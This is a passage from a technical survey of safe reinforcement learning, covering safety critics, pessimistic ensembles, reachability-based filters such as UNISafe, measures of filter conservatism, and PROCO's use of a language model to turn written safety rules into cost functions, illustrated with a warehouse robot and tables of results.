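| One critic | 0.030 | 16% |
| Smaller of two | 0.024 | 29% |
| Larger of two | 0.036 | 2.5% |

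Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, use the smaller of two safety critics' estimates to avoid overestimating costs and making the agent too cautious. Before each move in an Atari game, their system uses a world model to imagine 512 continuations of 15 steps, and the critics estimate the cost beyond the last step. A backup policy takes over unless at least 99% of the continuations look safe, so six false alarms are enough to interrupt the agent.

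Their system is less exposed to the usual bias than most, because the policy that the critics evaluate is trained only to maximize reward and does not search for actions with low predicted cost. However, taking the minimum of the two critics' predictions makes an already lenient rule more lenient. A continuation counts as unsafe only if its predicted cost reaches about 97% of the cost of a full violation. If one critic predicts nearly the full cost beyond the imagined steps and the other predicts 90% of it, the continuation counts as safe.

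With the safeguard, violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The experiment compared the whole safeguard with no safeguard, with one run per game, so it does not show whether taking the minimum helped.

### Combining an ensemble pessimistically

Later methods use disagreement between critics as a reason for caution. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, add k standard deviations to the ensemble's average:

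Q_upper = mean + k × standard deviation.

If this upper estimate is well below the cost limit during training, the next update improves reward, and if it is well above, the next update reduces cost. When the estimate is near the limit, the update combines both aims and removes the parts of each that work against the other.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) averages only the most pessimistic members of the ensemble, a measure called conditional value at risk. The next table applies these rules to four critics' predictions. The first column is for a narrow aisle, where the predictions differ (0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08). The second is for the dock, where all four critics predict 0.002.

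| Rule | Narrow aisle | Loading dock |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.002 |

With a limit of 0.02, only taking the minimum of the critics' estimates would allow the robot into the aisle. The choice of rule makes no difference at the dock, because the critics share the same mistake and their estimates don't differ.

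Ju and colleagues also changed what the critic learns. It predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright and running for the next H steps, and its training labels record what happened in simulation. The labels contain no guess about a′, so errors about unseen actions don't affect them. Steps shortly before a failure get more weight than earlier ones, because it is less certain that an earlier step made the failure unavoidable. To keep the critic from forgetting failures, they store them separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch, much as in *Look Before You Leap*.

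A safety filter then changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep predicted safety from dropping. In simulation, the robot withstood pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground better than one trained without a safety filter. With longer horizons, the critic caught more failures that build up slowly, but it was harder to train and sometimes too cautious in new conditions.

### Checking critics against a known answer

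On most tasks, nobody knows the true danger of every state, so researchers can only judge a critic by how the agent behaves. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) used two problems simple enough to solve exactly. In one, a particle must stay between −1 and 1 on a line and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. If it is at position 0.5 and moving toward 1 at speed 1, it needs a distance of 1²/2 = 0.5 to stop, so it can just stay in the range. At speed 1.2 it needs 0.72, so it leaves the range even at full braking. In the other problem, a car moving at constant speed must reach a circle.

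The researchers trained critics with different update rules on the same randomly chosen actions, then measured how often each critic ranked a safe state as safer than an unsafe one. The plain update did reasonably well on the particle and worse on the car. The conservative version did worse than the plain one on both, using the best of the four values of α they tried, which was the smallest, 0.01. Raising every prediction by the same amount would not have affected the ranking, so the added term must have changed the order of the states. They note that the term guarantees an overestimate only on average, not for each action.

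However, the test was unfavourable to the conservative rule. The policy under evaluation was the best possible safety controller, so the added term raised the predicted danger of the actions that avoid violations. Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed the term for a policy that pursues reward.

A third rule, from a branch of control theory called reachability analysis, ranked the states almost perfectly on both problems. It replaces the cost with a safety margin ℓ(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle. The target is

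(1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)}.

With γ close to 1, Q approaches the smallest margin that the robot will have from now on. If a robot is three metres from a shelf but will later pass within 0.4 metres of it, Q is about 0.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had an advantage, because it received a distance in every state while the others received a signal only at failures. This also helps in practice with shelves, because a laser scanner measures the distance to them on every safe trip, so the critic can learn about collisions without experiencing any. It would learn about the dock only if a sensor or a map also supplied the distance to the edge.

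### Learning only from recorded actions

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, use the same rule but remove the guess about a′. Their critic B rates states instead of actions, and its target uses only the next state in the recording:

(1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), B(s′)}.

On its own, this would measure how safe the recorded drivers were, including their poor choices. The researchers therefore penalize underestimates of safety more heavily than overestimates. If half the drivers in similar states had a margin of one metre and half had three metres, an ordinary average would be two metres. Weighting underestimates nine times as heavily raises the estimate to 2.8 metres, which better reflects what the robot could achieve by copying the better drivers. The critic is therefore optimistic about choices within the data and does not use imagined results of choices outside it. If the three-metre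 margins were due to luck rather than better driving, the estimate would be too high.

While the robot is running, a safety filter changes its action as little as possible to keep B from falling too fast. The filter requires a dynamics model, which the researchers also learn from the recordings. In a simulated vehicle task with one obstacle, a policy that imitated the recordings stayed safe in 48.9% of episodes, and adding the filter raised this to 98.3%.

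They also trained a critic through the learned dynamics model, which let it evaluate actions missing from the recorded data. With this critic, only 94.6% of episodes were safe, so the share with a violation roughly tripled, and the reward fell from 54.9 to 46.4. They attribute the difference to unsupported actions entering the training targets, the same problem as the robot going straight at the end of the aisle.

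V-OCBF avoids that error in training, but the filter still has to evaluate B wherever the robot goes, including places missing from the recordings. The method also needs the safety margin ℓ as an input, so it solves the problem of looking ahead but not the problem of learning the cost.

### What pessimism costs

A critic that rates every action as dangerous never underestimates danger. Guo and colleagues compared their method with CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to out-of-distribution actions. In their tests, four simulated robots had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals in the recordings, and costs are scaled so that 1 is the limit.

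| Robot | CPQ: reward | CPQ: cost | Guo and colleagues: reward | Guo and colleagues: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The ant trained with CPQ broke no rule but earned far less than the worst recording. The half-cheetah's cost was almost fifteen times the limit, despite CPQ's pessimism. Guo and colleagues' critics are pessimistic too, so their better results do not show that pessimism is unnecessary. Their method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so fewer unfamiliar actions need a penalty.

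A large safety margin can even become dangerous. Chen and colleagues gave a simulated race car a fixed safety controller based on a simplified model of the car. The controller braked hard whenever the predicted margin fell below 4.2 metres. At first the car completed almost 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without the controller, but it drove at less than 10 km/h. As the agent learned to go faster without triggering the controller, full braking began to make the car spin, and it completed less of the lap. A learned critic with a margin of three metres recovered more smoothly and did better overall. In a robot test, filters trained with conservative losses also did worse than an ordinary one.

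Pessimism can also make false alarms persist, as in RLSF, because the agent never tries a safe shortcut that the critic rejects. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that with a very large α, almost no action would pass the threshold and the agent would stop acting, so they limit the number of draws to 100. In their experiments, a stricter failure limit also slowed learning.

The formula for the added term suggests that this drawback is temporary if the agent can explore safely enough to try the shortcut. Once the agent has tried an action about as often as its policy would choose it, π/β is close to 1 and the extra estimated danger disappears, so the agent loses only time. With offline data, β never changes, so the critic permanently exaggerates the danger for any policy that keeps favouring the shortcut.

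### No violation to spread back

Suppose the recordings contain no violations, so c is 0 at every step. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere then matches every target, because 0 + γ × 0 = 0. Neither more training nor a different γ can improve this fit. The critics in an ensemble of this kind all predict 0, and a critic that predicts the next H steps is trained only on the label "safe". Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agent must fail a few times to learn.

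The conservative term can still raise the estimated danger of going straight onto the dock, but the increase depends only on π and β. If the policy favours a safe shortcut equally strongly and no driver ever took it, the shortcut's estimated danger rises by the same amount, and the critic has no basis for distinguishing the drop from the shortcut.

The reachability rule similarly depends on its data. In the particle problem, episodes ended at the first failure, so the critic had no data beyond the safe region, and Chen and colleagues report that it did not learn correct values there. A critic trained on the warehouse recordings cannot learn that the dock is dangerous unless somebody adds the missing violation from another source, such as a written rule against driving over an edge.

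## A robot safety filter that treats uncertain predictions as failures

A safety filter that counts uncertain predictions as violations can stop the warehouse robot at the loading dock even if its data include no falls. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter for robots that work from camera images. Their system, UNISafe, learns from offline data that include few or none of the possible violations, which they call failures.

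### When the imagined car jumps to safety

UNISafe extends LatentSafe, an earlier filter with three learned parts. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A failure classifier, which serves as the cost model, gives each latent state a score ℓ that is negative for a failure and positive otherwise. A safety critic V estimates the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. The critic uses the reachability rule from the racing experiments, with the classifier's score in place of a measured distance.

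The critic and a fallback policy that seeks the highest V train together, entirely on sequences generated by the world model. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V at the predicted state is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Seo and colleagues use a simulated car that must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle to show how this can fail. The training images never show the car inside the rectangle. If the car drives in, the world model predicts a next image with the car back in a familiar, safe place. The classifier correctly scores that place as safe, so the filter allows the car to drive into the rectangle. In the warehouse, a world model trained on aisles might likewise predict that a robot driving over the edge of the dock will continue along an aisle.

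The filter has to check whether the combination of the current state and the action is unfamiliar. Checking the predicted state alone would not help, because the car's position after the jump is ordinary.

### Counting uncertain steps as failures

UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arms. Each predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. If u is the disagreement about the step that led to a state, and ε is the highest disagreement the filter accepts, the state's safety margin is

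margin = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where κ is a positive constant that sets the scale of the second term. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the ensemble disagrees too much. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 2, three states in the warehouse might have these margins:

| State | ℓ | u | κ(ε − u) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a familiar aisle | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Contact with a shelf | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
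| Loading dock | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The dock has the best classifier score of the three and the worst margin.

The critic learns from this margin instead of from ℓ alone. Because V reflects the lowest margin on the way, an imagined jump back to safety can't cancel the uncertain step before it. Low values also spread backwards to earlier states, so a robot rolling towards the dock too fast to stop gets a negative V while it is still in the aisle. The fallback policy learns to steer towards familiar states before V becomes negative. A simple detector of unfamiliar states would only raise an alarm, not guide the robot away from them.

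If even the fallback policy's action leads to a step with u above ε, the robot halts and waits for a person. In a test with a real robot arm, a block of a different colour did not cause a halt, but larger changes to the scene did.

### Why ordinary noise should not count

Predictions can be uncertain because the data are missing or because the outcome really is random. Each network in UNISafe's ensemble therefore predicts a bell curve instead of a single value. The disagreement u is the spread of all the curves combined minus the average spread of the individual curves, with entropy as the measure of spread. For two networks whose curves have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, it simplifies to

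u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)).

Suppose the two networks' mean predictions of the robot's next position differ by 10 cm. If worn wheels make the robot drift at random, and both networks therefore predict a standard deviation of 10 cm, u is 0.12. If both predict a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.69, the maximum for two such networks. The variance between the two means, a simpler and widely used measure, is the same in both cases, so a filter based on it might stop a robot with worn wheels in an aisle that the recordings cover well.

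Because u leaves out noise, the filter can miss accidents caused by random outcomes. UNISafe judges an action by its average predicted outcome. If an action leads to a V of 0.9 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, the average is 0.72. If the networks all predict these odds, the filter would accept a 10% chance of failure.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this gap. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the same movement may either work or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. Seo and Bajcsy train a second network to select the worst outcome that is still plausible under the world model, and the filter looks for actions that remain safe even in that case. The second network is not allowed to select unfamiliar latent states, because otherwise it could make almost any action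 look dangerous. In tests with a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

### A threshold from familiar data alone

The quadcopter experiments used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe states that a classifier misses, which required recorded violations. UNISafe has no examples of unfamiliar steps, so Seo and colleagues instead limit how often familiar steps are flagged as unfamiliar. For the car, they set aside 500 trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps stay below, and they use the 476th lowest of these 500 levels as ε. For a new trajectory from the same source, the probability that more than 5% of its steps exceed ε is then at most 5%.

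This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not missed dangers. An ensemble that agreed everywhere, including at the dock, would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm.

Seo and colleagues tested the threshold on a car that had to stay within a central strip of the map. They trained the world model on 1,000 trajectories that never left the strip, so the data contained no failures. The car's motion is simple enough that they could calculate exactly which states are unsafe, including the infeasible ones. Balanced accuracy, the last column, is the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states.

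| Threshold | Missed dangers | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% | 0.71 |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% | 0.90 |

Ten equally confident networks can disagree by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, so a shift of 0.3 is about an eighth of the full range. Raising the threshold by that much did far more harm than lowering it by the same amount. The calibrated value worked well here, but the calibration data contain no dangerous situations, so the procedure can't detect a threshold that is too high.

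The same experiment confirmed that the filter has to check steps. A detector missed 44% of the unsafe states when it measured only how unusual the predicted latent state was, and 13% when it also took the action into account.

### Fewer toppled blocks, more unfinished runs

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, then tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions, with the same policy proposing the actions. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

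| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| LatentSafe | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Trained on successful runs only | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Conservative loss, recorded steps only | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Conservative loss, imagined steps too | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| UNISafe | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

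Compared with the filter trained only on successful runs, UNISafe mostly turned failures into unfinished runs and hardly raised the success rate. This is still an improvement, because stopping is usually better than toppling the stack. The version that used the variance of the means had the fewest failures, but it left so many runs unfinished that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter.

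UNISafe's advantage was clearer when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. It failed in 22% of runs and succeeded in 64%, while LatentSafe failed in 49% and succeeded in 51%.

The filters trained with the conservative losses, which raise the estimated danger of unfamiliar actions, did worse than LatentSafe. These losses shift the critic's values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Seo and colleagues chose a new cut-off from calibration data, but the filter that also trained on imagined steps still intervened on 55% of steps without reducing the failure rate.

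Penalizing uncertainty in the reward was also not enough to prevent failures. A policy trained with a reward that fell in proportion to u failed in 63% of runs without a filter. With UNISafe checking its actions, it failed in 26%, although another 33% remained unfinished. The filter rejects uncertain steps even when their reward is large enough to outweigh a penalty.

The test on a real robot used the game Jenga, in which a player pulls blocks out of a tower without toppling it. Towers can fall in many ways, and only 90 of the 720 training runs showed a failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe checking each action and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter threshold δ. Because every replayed sequence was dangerous, the result measures missed dangers and not false alarms. In a demonstration,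 a person steering the arm by remote control could still tilt and extract blocks with UNISafe running, but Seo and colleagues did not count needless interventions.

### When unfamiliar is safe and familiar is dangerous

UNISafe assumes that unfamiliar steps are likely to be dangerous, or at least that the world model's predictions about them can't be trusted. The claim about predictions has good support. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where the data were sparse. In Pong, for example, a ball that had left the field could jump back into play, much as the car jumped out of the rectangle. Three measures of prediction instability, including variation between random starting points, tracked the actual errors.

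Hansen and Wang use these measures to decide where to collect more data, so their agent seeks out the states that UNISafe avoids. They adapted the model to new tasks with as few as 50 new trajectories. Seeking out uncertain states works well in a simulator, but at the loading dock it would drive the robot towards the drop.

More data also make UNISafe's uncertainty rule unnecessary. In another car task, with a round obstacle in the centre of the map, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 safe trajectories and added random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The last two columns give each filter's balanced accuracy.

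| Random trajectories added | Share of failures in the data | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the data contained no failures, LatentSafe classified states no better than guessing, while UNISafe classified most of them correctly. Once failures made up 6.7% of the data, the two performed equally well.

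The obstacle task also shows that unfamiliar places can be safe. The car can avoid the obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, where nothing can harm it, but the training data contain no examples of this. UNISafe would have treated leaving the map as a failure, so the researchers used the car's true position in the simulator to switch off the uncertainty rule there. The warehouse operators could make a similar exception for a new aisle only if they knew it was safe. Without that exception, UNISafe would treat the aisle the same way as the dock.

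Extra caution can lead a robot into unfamiliar states. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned filters that hand control to a fallback policy at different levels of predicted danger. Handing over earlier did not steadily reduce violations. The fallback policy had trained mainly on states close to danger, so it could act unpredictably when given control earlier. But each setting had only 50 trials, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

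Familiar situations can be dangerous too, if the robot's sensors don't register the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. All 180 training runs showed this task, so the situation was familiar, but colour images revealed little about the wax's temperature. A filter that learned from colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted it.

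In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The world model, given only colour images, predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. There is no particular reason to expect the members of an ensemble trained on the same images to disagree about these movements.

Disagreement can also fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer, the family of world models that includes UNISafe's, on four simulated balancing and walking tasks. The models predicted 50 steps ahead from unfamiliar states. The ensemble's disagreement started high but quickly fell to its usual level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions had drifted back towards states common in the training data.

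UNISafe can detect such a drift if it starts with a jump large enough to push u above ε, because V keeps the lowest margin along the way. If the drift is spread over many small steps, each with u below ε, the filter would miss it.

### Adjusting caution to observed errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a test in which the networks in UNISafe's ensemble all make similar wrong predictions. A simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training trajectories. The networks have all learned the normal speed, so their disagreement stays below the threshold until the car hits an obstacle.

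*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes another filter, which adjusts its caution while the robot is moving, but that filter also failed in this test. It becomes more cautious when the critic's estimate is higher than the target computed one step later. The critic had learned from the same wrong world model, so its estimates were consistent with each other, and the filter's warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

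After every step, Cao and Bansal's own method encodes the new camera image and measures the distance between the resulting latent state and the predicted one. It sets a radius q from recent errors. For the next action, the filter uses the lowest V it can find within q of the predicted state. Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state but 0.1 at another state within the radius. With a threshold of 0.15, LatentSafe would accept the action and the new filter would reject it. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the two filters behave almost alike.

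The radius adapts by a simple rule. It is set so that a share α_t of the errors recorded so far are larger than q, and after each step

α_(t+1) = α_t + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. A miss lowers α by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four accurate steps therefore offset one miss, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds the radius. A calibration set fixes the largest radius allowed, and the filter starts with that value because it has not yet observed any errors.

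Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, it had the fewest failures. They then made the predictions worse by delaying the camera images or changing the length of a time step. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures than UNISafe but the highest success rate.

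In tests on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, both filters prevented many failures when the researchers replayed a sudden jerk. When the camera images were delayed, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. UNISafe's ensemble did not respond, probably because the delayed images still looked familiar.

The method reacts to prediction errors, and at the loading dock the first error might come too late. The floor is flat up to the edge, so the world model's predictions could remain accurate until a wheel goes over. Searching for a lower V within the radius may not help either, because the critic was trained without any falls and may give every nearby state a high value. In the slippery zone, the critic already accounted for the obstacle and was wrong only about how fast the car would reach it. Cao and Bansal describe their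 method as reactive and do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

### The safe actions a filter has to refuse

A filter may have to refuse safe actions even when its threshold is well calibrated. If the encoder gives nearly the same latent state to a clear aisle and a blocked one, the filter can only stop the robot in both or in neither. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this forces on a filter. They group recorded steps into cells by similarity of latent state and action. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a step that led to a violation.

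Suppose the warehouse recordings contain 1,000 safe steps and 20 hazards, and 400 of the safe steps share a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse all 20 hazards only by refusing every cell that contains one. It must therefore refuse at least those 400 safe steps, or 40% of all safe steps, which equals the overlap. A filter that refuses those cells and no others reaches this minimum. Mootz and colleagues' proof uses the same argument for any number of steps and cells.

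They compared three representations in a simulated maze where a ball has to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The ball's sensors give its position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera image. The first representation is the latent state of the world model that plans the ball's route. The second comes from the same kind of model with safety labels added to its training, as in UNISafe. The third comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. For each representation, they trained a classifier and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards.

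| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with it touching a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced that to 7% without lowering the share of goals reached. The other two filters led to fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

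To test whether each representation contained the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter based on the world model treated both scenes alike in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder accepted the action where it was safe and rejected it where it was hazardous in 86% of pairs. Both filters had received images that showed the block, but the world model's encoder had not kept the block in its representation.

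The filter based on the world model met its overall limit of accepting about 2% of hazards, but it accepted 15% of those caused by the block. The average obscured this weakness because it included other hazards, such as hitting a wall. A warehouse filter could likewise meet its limit on shelf collisions while accepting every fall.

The overlap is a strict minimum only for filters that make one decision per cell and refuse every recorded hazard. The trained classifiers could distinguish steps within a cell and were allowed to miss a few hazards, so they refused a far smaller share of safe actions than the overlap. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent states. For the separate encoder, it was 0.52 to 0.54 with 50 groups and 0.37 with 200. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

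The measure also depends on which hazards the recordings contain. If they include no falls at the loading dock, an encoder could give the dock and an ordinary aisle the same latent state without raising the overlap, because their shared cell would not be marked as hazardous.

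## Generating violations from a written rule and a learned model

The warehouse operators know that a robot must not drive over an edge, although none of their recordings shows a fall. PROCO, a system by Xue and colleagues, turns this kind of knowledge into training data. A language model translates a written safety rule into a cost function, and a dynamics model generates steps that break the rule. People don't have to stage failures, as the drone researchers did, or judge generated clips one by one, as in ReQueST.

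### Safe recordings that end in danger

Suppose a robot rolls towards a shelf too fast to stop, and an operator grabs it just before the collision. The recording contains no violation, yet its last few states are infeasible. A policy that learns from this recording may approach shelves at the same speed when nobody is there to catch the robot.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable. In their example of a braking car, the agent never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. Their proofs, like those of Xue and colleagues, therefore assume that a violation follows within H steps of any infeasible state. In their method, engineers specify which states are violations, and the agent receives a penalty C at every step after one. If the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, the best policy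 avoids infeasible states whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed 0.11, because the agent receives it forever. With H = 100, C has to exceed 1.73, because the agent can collect more reward before the violation.

PROCO builds on FISOR, a method for offline data introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024). FISOR trains its safety critic with the reachability rule from the racing experiments, but reverses the sign. The function h(s) is 1 if state s is a violation and −1 otherwise. Q(s, a) estimates the highest future value of h after action a in state s, and V(s) approximates the lowest Q among the actions recorded in that state.

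A positive V therefore means that no recorded action can prevent a violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur t steps ahead gives a value of at least −1 + 2 × 0.99^t, which is positive for t up to 68.

The boundary is easier to learn when zero is in the middle of the range. A sum of costs is never negative, so a safe state must score exactly 0, and small errors make many safe states look infeasible. When Zheng and colleagues used such a sum instead, the average reward on eight tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest total rewards in the recordings.

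FISOR's policy imitates recorded actions, weighting them differently in feasible and infeasible states. In a feasible state, it ignores every action with a positive Q and gives the others more weight the higher their expected reward. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and favours the actions that reduce the danger most. Without this second rule, the policy never learned to recover, and the average cost on six driving tasks rose from 0.53 to 4.09, above the limit of 1.

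If the data contains no violations, the critic can predict −1 for every action. All actions then pass the safety test, and FISOR only maximizes reward.

### From a sentence to a cost function

PROCO generates the missing violations, starting from a safety rule written in ordinary words. Xue and colleagues give a language model this rule, a description of the numbers that make up a state, and an instruction to be a little stricter than the rule. The language model returns a short Python function that outputs 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones.

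A program then tests the function on real data, including up to 100 recorded violations. The function must flag all of these violations and between 10% and 30% of the recorded safe states. If it fails, the program reports the percentages to the language model, which revises the function. If ten attempts fail, the program keeps the version that came closest.

In one task, a robot must push a box while staying more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching any pillar. The robot's state includes its distance from both. The language model needed three attempts:

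| Attempt | Margin around hazards | Margin around pillars | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

In a task where a two-legged robot must not exceed a speed limit, the real violations exposed a different problem that nobody could have found by reading the rule. The robot's state contains its speed only at the end of each time step, but the robot can break the limit during the step and slow down again. A function that flagged speeds from 5% below the limit therefore missed two of the 100 violations, and one with a 10% margin missed one. The final version used a 15% margin.

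Unlike a trained cost model, a function of this kind applies the same 0.6-metre margin to a pillar in an unvisited corner as to one in the recordings, and it has no base rate to default to. Whether it is right in the unvisited corner depends on the rule and the sensors.

### Why a stricter rule shortens the imagined path

The dynamics model is an ensemble of the best five of seven networks. From a recorded state, it predicts the result of the current policy's action with random noise added. If any of the five predicted states breaks the strict rule, the imagined step counts as a violation. This is more cautious than *Look Before You Leap*, which averaged its classifiers' scores.

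The program keeps only the imagined sequences that contain a violation. The critic learns from these and from the recorded steps, relabelled with the strict function. Its training targets for imagined steps use the worst of the five predictions. PROCO raises the estimated danger only where a recorded or imagined state breaks the rule, whereas a conservative critic raises it for unfamiliar actions whatever their outcome.

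Discarding the safe sequences limits the damage from a poor dynamics model. PROCO would discard a sequence like the imagined jump back to safety in the UNISafe experiments, so the critic could not learn from it that the action was safe. Xue and colleagues prove that, whatever the model's errors, adding the remaining sequences never makes the critic reclassify a recorded state from infeasible to feasible. A poor model can still cause false alarms or fail to predict a real danger.

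The strict rule also makes an accurate long-range model less necessary. For an infeasible state, Xue and colleagues show that the estimated danger is at least

(1 − γ^t) h_min + γ^t E[h] − γ^t t K δ.

Here h_min is the value of h for a safe state, t is the number of steps to the violation, and E[h] is the average of h at that point. δ is the model's error, and K measures how strongly such errors affect h. The last term grows with t and can hide a real danger.

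Suppose a robot is 60 cm from a shelf, moves 10 cm per step and can no longer stop, so it will hit the shelf in six steps. If the strict function flags every state within 50 cm of a shelf, the violation is only one step away, and the error term is about a sixth as large. The model's error would probably shrink too, because a one-step prediction doesn't use the model's own earlier predictions as inputs.

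In practice, the researchers imagined only one step. With two steps, the average cost across their tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.87, and with five steps it rose to 4.41. The increase came from navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn. Longer paths did little harm in tasks with walking, running and swimming robots. Thomas and colleagues, who also used simulated walking and running robots, found that imagining ten steps worked slightly better than imagining five.

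### Seventeen tasks without violations

Xue and colleagues started with benchmark recordings for 12 navigation tasks and five tasks with a speed limit. They removed every violation from the training data but set aside 100 per task to check the cost functions. They tested PROCO with the offline methods FISOR, LSPC and CAPS.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
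| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

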